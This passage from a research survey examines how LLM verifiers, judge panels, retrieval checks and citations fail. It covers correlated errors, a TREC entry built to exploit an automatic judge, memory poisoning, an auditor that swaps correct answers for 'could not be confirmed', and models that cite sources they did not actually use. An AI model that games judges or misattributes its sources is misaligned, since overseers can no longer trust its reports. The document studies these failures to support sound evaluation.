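The table assumes that every error has some chance of being caught. Blind spots have none, so their α is 1. If a share *s* of the wrong answers are blind spots, precision can never exceed

π / (π + (1 − π)s)

If half of the candidates are correct and 10% of errors fall in blind spots, precision can't exceed 91%. On the hard search described earlier, where only 5% of candidates were correct, the same blind spots would limit precision to about 34%.

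More checks can also lower precision, because a verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. Han gives an example in which it accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, with both rates varying from answer to answer:

| Number of checks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 62.3% |

In this example, correct answers that nearly always pass are rarer than errors that nearly always pass. After several checks, the verifier accepts most of the surviving errors but keeps rejecting surviving correct answers. By Han's formula, only about 18% of correct answers remain after five checks and 1% after twenty. A calculation that assumed the checks were independent would have predicted a precision of nearly 100% after twenty checks.

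A developer can estimate the correlation by checking a set of known wrong answers twice. If each check accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and 153 pass both, the correlation is 0.3. The wrong answers need to come from the generator the verifier will be checking, since the verifier may catch another model's errors more easily. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five checks per answer could hardly distinguish errors that always passed from errors that passed 97% of the time, but fifty checks could.

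Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the tables illustrate how correlated checks behave and don't predict the precision of any real system. The theory also treats all the checks as interchangeable, which suits repeated checks by one model better than checks by different models.

### Extra rounds in practice

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), the follow-up to Cross-Context Review, tested extra rounds of review with Claude Opus 4.6. It reused the 30 short works with five planted errors each. In one condition, the model reviewed each work once in a new session. In three others, it reviewed each work a second time, also in a new session, and these conditions differed in the information it received from the first round.

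| What the reviewer had in the second round | Planted errors found (out of 5) | False reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| The work and its earlier questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| The work, its questions and answers to them | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Only the work | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

The figures are averages per work. A single review scores higher here than in Song's first experiment because a new program for matching reports to errors recognised more of the matches.

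The second round found a few more planted errors but added many more false reports. When the reviewer had the questions and answers, false reports rose by 62%. According to Song, the reviewer had already found the easy errors and invented problems when asked for more. In a pilot, it also started to criticise the answers to its questions instead of the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reanalyses Song's first experiment, summarises a related explanation, that a second round by the same model amplifies its existing mistakes without bringing a new perspective.

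The result doesn't show that every second review makes a model's judgement worse. Song combined the reports from both rounds, which was almost bound to add some false ones, and tested only one model, on planted errors. When Song instead ran three separate reviews and kept only the problems that appeared in at least two, the F1 score was 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for one review. Requiring agreement still keeps any false report that at least two reviews share.

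False reports do more damage when a system acts on them. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that improves agents by adding checks, notes or search steps and keeping those that help on a few development tasks. One check it tried was an auditor that re-examined every finished answer to questions about long conversations. The researchers compared each answer with and without the auditor, using the same evidence and graders who didn't know which was which. The auditor changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the point could not be confirmed.

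In another test, an auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers to questions about records of agents using tools. It corrected five wrong answers but made nine right ones wrong, even though it could consult the original files. A more selective version checked only answers to questions about counts and states, and kept the draft unless the files contradicted it. It corrected six answers and made four wrong.

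These counts are small enough that chance could explain the differences. Some evidence also favours the auditors. On the conversation questions, a version of the system with two auditors scored 82.2%, compared with 80.3% for the version the researchers kept. But the two versions differed in other ways, so the comparison of individual answers is a better test of the auditor.

The program did keep some earlier checks. On the agent records, one check compared each note with its source as the agent wrote the note, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. On the conversation questions, the final system checked claims when it combined evidence from several searches. Removing its checks lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2% in the final test. An error in a note can affect many later answers, so catching it early helps more. These checks also had a specific passage to compare with the claim.

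### Different models, same mistakes

Most of these repeated checks used the same model each time. Han recommends making the checks less alike, for example by using a model from another family. How much that helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

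Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the models.

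Some of this agreement may have causes other than similar training. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models trained differently would agree on them more often than if they chose at random. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Whatever the cause, a verifier that only compares the candidate with its own answer will accept a wrong answer they share. When Kim and colleagues graded models this way, the verifier overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted the errors they shared with it, and underestimated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

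Adding more models to the panel doesn't remove these shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their decisions with the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

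number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On three other sets of problems, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A developer needs some problems with known answers to find out which model is best, but weighting the votes by each model's known accuracy hardly helped the panel.

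Choosing models from different families didn't solve the problem. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.9. Asking all nine models to reason step by step also reduced it to 1.9.

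The panel was more useful for showing which judgements to trust. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those judgements were right. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The 9.1% error rate for unanimous votes is still far above the 0.02% that Kohli calculates for nine independent judges, so a unanimous vote can't replace a check on an important answer. The panel may do better on questions with clear answers, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

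### A less similar verifier may also be less accurate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different family may help so little. They calculate how often two verifiers accept the same false claim. If the verifiers have false acceptance rates α₁ and α₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

α₁α₂ + ρ√(α₁(1 − α₁)α₂(1 − α₂))

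The product α₁α₂ is the rate we would expect if the verifiers were independent, and the rest comes from their tendency to accept the same errors. When α₁ and α₂ are equal, the total matches Han's formula for two checks.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. If one is replaced by an equally accurate model from another family, and this lowers the correlation to 0.26, the rate falls to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears.

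Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models from five families, tested on true and false claims. They used probes, simple programs that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower average correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but both models accepted a false claim only slightly less often (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type, pairs from different families were again less correlated, but both models accepted a false claim slightly more often (8.9% versus 8.4%).

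These results don't contradict the larger gains in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims that neither had written, so a model's preference for its own errors couldn't affect the result. A different verifier can avoid that preference and still share many mistakes with the generator. So it makes sense to choose a verifier by measuring how many of the generator's wrong answers it accepts, not just by which company made it.

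That measurement normally requires answers already known to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without such answers by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, both have made a mistake, whichever claim is true. The number of such contradictions is therefore a minimum for the number of shared errors. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

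## How do retrieval systems judge the documents they have fetched?

A document can correct a mistake that two models share, but only if the system finds the right document and recognises that it answers the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the problem with a trivia question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name.

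A retriever might return a document explaining that a 404 error means a web server can't find the requested page. This document is relevant because it concerns the subject of the question, but it doesn't name a laboratory. A passage that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is also sufficient because it supplies an answer. The system then has to judge whether its sources agree and decide whether to answer, search again or report that it found nothing.

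Agreement matters here because the story appears to be untrue. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the Web at CERN, has called it a myth. A system that found only the CERN passage would have relevant and sufficient evidence for a wrong answer.

The original RAG design judges documents only for relevance and leaves any further judgment to the generator. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) points out that longer retrieved texts are more likely to include what the model needs, but also bring in irrelevant material that makes its answers worse.

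### Self-RAG and Corrective RAG

Two early designs added some of the missing judgements. In Self-RAG the generator makes them, and in Corrective RAG a separate model does.

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained Llama 2 models to write short labels alongside their text. For each sentence, the model works as follows:

1. It decides whether fetching documents would help.
2. If so, a retriever fetches several passages. The model labels each one relevant or irrelevant and writes a version of the next sentence from it.
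3. It labels each version as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by its passage, and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5.
4. It ranks the versions and continues from the best ones.

The ranking uses the score

score = probability of the sentence + relevance + support + 0.5 × usefulness

where the last three terms are the probabilities that the model gives to the best label of each kind. A developer can change the weights without retraining the model. When Asai and colleagues gave support more weight, citations became more accurate but the text became less fluent.

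The labels came from GPT-4, which judged thousands of examples for each type of label. A second model learned to imitate those judgements and labelled the 150,000 examples used to train the generator. The generator therefore learned GPT-4's judgements indirectly and may have inherited some of its errors. In use, Self-RAG is a form of self-verification, though the model can compare its sentence with a retrieved passage.

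On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the smaller Self-RAG model answered 54.9% correctly. The same base model, trained on the same questions and answers but without the labels or passages, answered 48.7% correctly when given retrieved documents. People who checked 50 samples mostly agreed with the labels for relevance and support.

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, instead used a separate evaluator about a ninth the size of the generator. It scores each document for relevance to the question, and the scores trigger one of three actions:

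- "Correct" means that at least one document scored above an upper threshold. The system cuts the documents into short strips and keeps the relevant ones.
- "Incorrect" means that every document scored below a lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- "Ambiguous" covers everything in between. The system uses both the trimmed documents and a web search.

Despite their names, these labels describe the retrieved documents, not the answer. With an ordinary Llama 2 model, the method raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9%. Adding web results to every question raised it only to 52.2%, so the gain didn't come just from having more documents. Trimming seems to have mattered most. Accuracy fell to 49.8% without it, while treating "Incorrect" cases as "Ambiguous" lowered accuracy by only half a point.

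Yan and colleagues trained a small, separate model to judge retrieved documents. It judged them correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the best of three ChatGPT prompts. But its training labels came from PopQA, the same dataset it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that a small separate model is generally a better judge.

A separate evaluator is easier to move between systems. Self-RAG's method scored only 29.0% on PopQA with the ordinary Llama 2 model, which had not been trained to write the labels. With the Self-RAG model as generator, Corrective RAG did better than Self-RAG on PopQA (59.8% against 54.9%) but worse on biographies (74.1 against 81.2 on a factual accuracy score). Combining the two methods gave the best results on both tests.

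Both designs judge passages one at a time and have no step that compares them. If one passage placed room 404 at CERN and another said the room never existed, both could receive high scores.

A relevance score can also be a poor guide to whether a passage contains the answer. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with a different generator and tested it on 1,385 PopQA questions. The evaluator returned "Correct" for 754 of them, and the system answered 78% of those correctly. If we count a "Correct" label as accepting the final answer, β is about 0.78 and α is about 0.26.

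The system did much worse on questions about a person's religion. It answered only 5% of these 40 questions correctly, even though the evaluator chose "Correct" more often than either other label. Yalavarthi suggests that the system found passages about the right person that didn't mention their religion. An analysis of nine examples supports this explanation, since the evaluator relied mainly on whether the names in the question and document matched. Nine examples are too few to establish how the evaluator usually works.

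### Do the documents contain an answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sufficiency from relevance. It defines documents as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in them. A system can apply this test while running because the test doesn't require knowing the true answer. But documents that supply a false answer can also pass, as in the room 404 example.

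Under this definition, documents are insufficient if the answer depends on a connection they don't state. A document saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it. Documents that contradict each other are insufficient unless they contain enough information to resolve the conflict, so this test covers some of what the earlier designs missed.

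To apply the definition automatically, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They also tested how five models answered these questions:

| Model | Sufficient documents: right | declined | wrong | Insufficient documents: right | declined | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
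| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the documents were insufficient, the models still answered between 27% and 50% of the questions. All except GPT-4o got most of those answers wrong. Only 52 questions had insufficient documents, so small differences between models mean little.

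Retrieval can make a model more willing to guess. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had them. Some of that drop is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan also report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without documents, and 66.1% when the documents had too little information to answer the question. That comparison probably overstates the effect, since questions tend to be harder when retrieval fails.

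Declining to answer whenever the documents are insufficient would be too strict. On three larger sets of questions, leading models answered 35% to 62% correctly in such cases. Sometimes the model had already learned the answer in training, or the documents supplied a fact it lacked. Some questions were yes/no, which a model can get right by guessing, and the automatic rater had mislabelled some cases.

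Joren and colleagues predicted whether a model's answer would be wrong using the model's confidence and a label for whether the retrieved documents contained enough information to answer the question. The system declined to answer when it predicted an error. When the system answered the same share of questions, this method was up to about 10 percentage points more accurate than using confidence alone. For Gemma on one dataset, adding the label did not improve accuracy.

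Training a model to decline was less successful. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, including 400 whose documents were insufficient and whose answers they had replaced with "I don't know". On one dataset, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Searching again or giving up

Newer systems can use a sufficiency check to direct the next search and to decide when to stop. In Google's system, a component called the Sufficient Context Agent performs this check. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a doctor asking about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medication and diet but nothing about allergies. The agent compares the question with the retrieved passages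 and a rough draft of the answer, then reports what is missing. Another agent uses that report to run a new search for terms such as "rashes".

Corrective RAG can also search again, but its evaluator provides only a score. The Sufficient Context Agent describes what information is missing, which gives the next search something specific to look for. In another example, the system had found the two most watched television finales but not their running times. A search for the running times found both, and the system calculated that the *M\*A\*S\*H* finale was 52 minutes longer than that of *Cheers*.

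Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly, even when it had to choose between four collections of documents. Standard RAG did worse, but the two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Sufficient Context Agent contributed. It also provides little evidence about what happens when the documents contain no answer. If the patient had no allergic reaction, the notes might not mention allergies, and the agent would have to decide when a failed search is good enough evidence that there was no reaction.

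*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents detect when they haven't found enough. Its test, WebDetective, has 200 questions that require following links through a modified copy of Wikipedia. In one, the agent must find the father of the footballer Kane Cornes. The intended route goes from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole and her husband Graham. The researchers masked each name until the agent had opened the previous page, so it couldn't skip ahead by searching for the answer.

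An agent counted as having enough evidence if the pages it had opened, together with facts it could recall when asked separately, covered the whole route, or if another model could answer correctly from those pages alone. Refusals were scored with F1, which combines how often the agent refused when it lacked evidence with how often its refusals were justified.

| Model | Had enough evidence | Answered correctly | F1 for refusals |
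|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 9.4% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 28.6% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 13.5% | 54.0% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 53.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 lacked evidence for 42 questions. An agent that refused only two of them, plus one question it had enough evidence to answer, would get the same F1 score as GPT-5. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the highest refusal score of the 25 models but answered few questions correctly.

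The F1 scores are difficult to compare, because they depend on how often evidence is missing. If that share is *u*, an agent that refuses every question scores

F1 = 2u / (1 + u)

The figure would be 35% with GPT-5's evidence and 63% with Doubao-1.6-Flash's. All 25 models scored lower than they would have by refusing everything. An agent that refused everything would be useless, so a refusal score needs to appear alongside the share of questions answered correctly. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

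Song and colleagues also built a system, EvidenceLoop, that breaks each proposed answer into claims and checks them against stored sources. With DeepSeek-R1, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to 25.0%, or ten more correct answers. The refusal score barely changed, from 18.8% to 18.0%. EvidenceLoop stops as soon as its verifier accepts an answer, so each retry is another chance to accept a wrong one, as in any search with retries.

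### When the same model ranks and grades

Developers also use language models to measure how well a retrieval system works. If the same model ranks the documents and then grades the ranking, the grade measures the model's agreement with itself. For example, a model that wrongly rates a page about server errors as the best result for a question about room 404 will put that page first, then give the ranking a high grade.

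Since 1991, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where teams test search systems on shared collections of documents. People traditionally judge which documents are relevant, and a typical task takes about six assessors two to four weeks. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released a program that uses a language model to make these judgments, and reported high correlations on TREC data from 2019 to 2023.

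The comparisons usually use Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two judges rank a set of systems:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs ranked in opposite orders)

A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that the judges disagree about half of the pairs. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found a τ of 0.89 between UMBRELA and human judges at TREC 2024, so they disagreed about 5.5% of pairs. It concluded that UMBRELA's judgements could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform.

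*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) broadly confirmed the high overall figure but disputed the conclusion. Some of the 75 entries were so weak that any judge could spot them. Among the best 20, which are the systems a researcher has to beat to show progress, τ was only 0.51.

Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit an automatic judge. It collected the top results from 15 other searches and had GPT-4o choose among them. UMBRELA ranked this entry fifth, while human judges put it 28th.

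To see what would happen if everyone did something similar, Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's judgements to reorder the results of every system. They then compared UMBRELA's ranking of the systems with the human one:

| Systems compared | τ for the original systems | τ after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

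The negative value means the judges disagreed about seven of the ten pairs among the top five systems. That figure is uncertain because people had judged only 27 queries and reordering had made the systems more alike. Among the top 20, circularity added little to the existing disagreement.

UMBRELA scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1 after they used it to reorder their documents, while human judgements gave them only 0.68 to 0.72. The reordering had improved the systems by human standards too, so UMBRELA was a useful ranker. But its scores greatly exaggerated how good the systems were once they had used it for ranking.

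Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that ranking documents and judging their relevance are the same task, so using a model's judgements as the reference limits the performance an evaluation can measure. A better system would score lower wherever it disagreed with that model, even if it was right. Human judgements also impose a limit, but Soboroff considers that limit appropriate because search systems exist to serve people.

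Soboroff accepts that a model may be a useful judge if it has information that the systems under test lack. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) makes a similar point and adds that a judge might be too expensive to use for retrieval. But the expense does little to keep developers from using the judge in retrieval if they can afford to run it on just the top few documents.

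The high correlations and the warnings are compatible. According to *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), UMBRELA's agreement with human assessors on individual documents ranged from 0.42 to 0.50 across five years of TREC data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mistakes on single documents can average out over many queries and leave the ranking of systems nearly unchanged, unless they consistently favour one kind of system. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that language-model judges do have such a bias, significantly favouring rankings made by language models.

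The same concern applies when a model grades written answers. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Qwen tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the combined judgement of five models. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 both to write and to grade answers. It compared only answers that GPT-5.1 had written, so any preference GPT-5.1 had for its own style couldn't favour either side, and it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recheck 50 queries. These steps make the comparison fairer, but GPT-5.1 could still miss a factual error that appeared in both answers.

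### Retrieving what a model wrote earlier

A search agent can create a similar circle within its own memory. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of search agents, describe how such an agent's working memory, *M*, grows in two ways. It adds each retrieved observation, *o*, and each conclusion, *c*, that the model draws:

after retrieval: M becomes M ∪ {o}

after reasoning: M becomes M ∪ {c}

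An agent bases its next step on both the documents it has retrieved and its own earlier output. Some agents also keep long-term memories and search them in later sessions. Suppose an agent reads the story that Room 404 was at CERN and saves the claim as a note. If it later retrieves both the story and the note, it may seem to have two sources when it has only one. Mishra and colleagues list the spread of such errors through an agent's later steps among the main risks of these systems, along with "memory poisoning".

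Suppose a certain kind of source makes a claim 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. By the odds formula, each independent source that makes the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by three. Starting from even odds, one source raises the probability to 75% and a second raises it to 90%. If the second source only copies the first, the probability stays at 75%, however many copies the agent finds.

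The web can produce the same effect without any stored memory. If someone publishes a chatbot's answer, a later search may return it alongside the page the chatbot originally used. A model that judges the results may not filter it out. In a preliminary study, Balog and colleagues found no evidence that language-model judges were biased against AI-generated text. That is reassuring for fairness, but a judge may therefore give a machine-written copy as much credit as an original report.

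This argument explains how false confirmation can arise, but not how often it does. As a partial safeguard, EvidenceLoop gives every retrieved document an identification number and attaches it to any summary, so the verifier can return to the original text. Two notes with the same number count as one source. The numbers don't show whether two separate web pages copied the same chatbot.

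## Does a citation show that an answer was checked?

The identification numbers in EvidenceLoop let its verifier trace a summary back to a document. A citation may not let readers do the same for a claim, even though it suggests that the system took the claim from the source. A model can also write a claim from memory and then cite whichever document seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization.

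A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source in producing the claim. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin":

| | The model used the source | The model answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the claim** | It reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" in a document and cites that document. | It remembers that Berlin is the capital and cites the same document because it agrees. |
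| **The source doesn't support the claim** | It reads that the German parliament meets in Berlin, guesses that Berlin is the capital, and cites that document. | It remembers that Berlin is the capital and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the name appears there. |

The document about parliament doesn't show which city is the capital, since a parliament can meet outside the capital, as the Dutch one does. Wallat and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful citation also requires the source to support the claim, so it would exclude that example.

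In the top row, the reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by changing the documents and seeing how the model responds.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test that works as follows:

1. A model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from the answer and add them to a passage that the model didn't cite for that claim. The passage it did cite stays in place.
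3. The model answers the question again.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the claim.

They tested Command R+, a model designed for RAG, and counted only the answers that repeated the copied words. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of those answers when the passage was relevant to the question, and in 12% when they had picked the passage at random.

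Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

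They also added a control that the original test lacked: they measured how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted that rate. The control rate is zero for passages the model had retrieved but not cited, because removing the words restores the original prompt. For passages swapped in from another question, it was only 0.2%.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected them for already being cited. Without that comparison, the 79% to 90% rate after planting would look like very frequent post-rationalization.

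Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model, using rewards for right answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before:

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
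| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate at roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three sets, but the rate on QAMPARI was about one in eleven. None of the agents clearly improved on the base model, and the only statistically significant change was that R-Search did 3 points worse on web pages. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and the agents had to use passages supplied by the researchers rather than search for their own. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the rewards never depended on which passage an agent cited.

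These percentages measure how easily a few words can move a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A model that answers from memory may cite the right passage both times, and the test would miss it. The test may also count some reasonable citations as unfaithful, because the model was told to answer only from the passages and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurs.

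### Changing the fact instead

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether the answer depends on the passages. They took a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. The model had used the passages if it then gave the false number, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

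Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of these claims, even though the number no longer appeared in any passage.

The rates depend on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, and for 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. An early version of the test left the original number visible in the titles of some passages, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

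A model may follow the documents it is given even when it can answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. This test can't establish which source the model used when its memory and the documents agree, as they usually do.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. In one run, it also received the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other, an irrelevant sentence. They then copied the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, from one run into the other. By copying one part at a time, they could see which parts made the model more or less likely to add a citation.

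An important early step matched the name in the document with the name in the question. The question was the same in both runs, yet replacing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. Many other components contributed after that. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential, although we would expect them to be if the model cited a document because the answer came from there.

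Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that decides whether to cite may run alongside the one that writes the answer, and may rely heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. That could help explain why a few planted words can move a citation. But they studied one small model, mostly with a single document, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so the separation between answering and citing remains an inference. Strengthening the components they had found restored more than 90% of missing citations in the simple setting. On harder questions that needed several documents, it raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

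### Looking for a source after writing the answer

Some systems are designed to write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced an early example, RARR, in 2022. It searches for evidence about the claims in a finished text and revises those that the evidence contradicts. Wallat and colleagues classify citations added after the answer as unfaithful by design, because the source could not have influenced the original wording.

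Such a search can still be a real check if its results can count against the answer, as RARR's can and as they did when Avianca's lawyers searched for *Varghese*. A system that only looks for a passage to attach to the answer is closer to Schwartz asking for "case law in support".

A search for support can also succeed by accident, because each extra passage gives the checker another chance to accept one that doesn't support the answer. The same problem arises when a system searches for answers until one passes.

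What the model is shown when it judges a source also matters. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that drafts an answer and then judges whether each retrieved passage helps answer the question. The instructions for this step include the question and the passage but not the draft, so the model can't favour a passage merely because it agrees with the draft. However, a helpful passage may not support a particular sentence in the answer.

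Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, built a system that repairs citations. If a passage doesn't seem to support a claim, the system picks the other passage that shares the most important words with it. A passage that contradicts the claim can share those words too, so a separate checker then judges the new passage. If the new passage also fails, the system keeps the sentence but marks its citation as unverified. On real outputs, most of the claims it rightly flagged had no supporting passage among those supplied. The search can therefore end without finding support, though it looks only for support and leaves the claim unchanged.

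### Can readers verify the claim anyway?

A reader who opens the article about Heath Ledger can confirm that he played the Joker, whether or not the model used the article. Abbas and colleagues distinguish corroborative citations, which show where to find support for a claim, from contributive ones, which show where the claim came from. People often cite for corroboration, as when a lawyer remembers a rule and then looks up a decision that states it.

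If a model answers from memory and then cites a source that agrees, the citation may be better evidence than one to the source the answer came from, because the model's memory and the cited source can count as two independent sources. This advantage disappears if the model originally learned the fact from the cited source, which is quite possible with Wikipedia.

This reply is good for someone who only wants to know whether a source supports a claim. It is weaker for a reader who takes the citation to mean that the system weighed the evidence. A source chosen because it agrees with an answer shows only that one source agrees, and others may not. Germain's page about eating hot dogs would pass as corroboration for the contest he made up. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be too complex for a simple check of whether they support a claim.

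The reply also assumes that readers open the source, and that it does support the claim.

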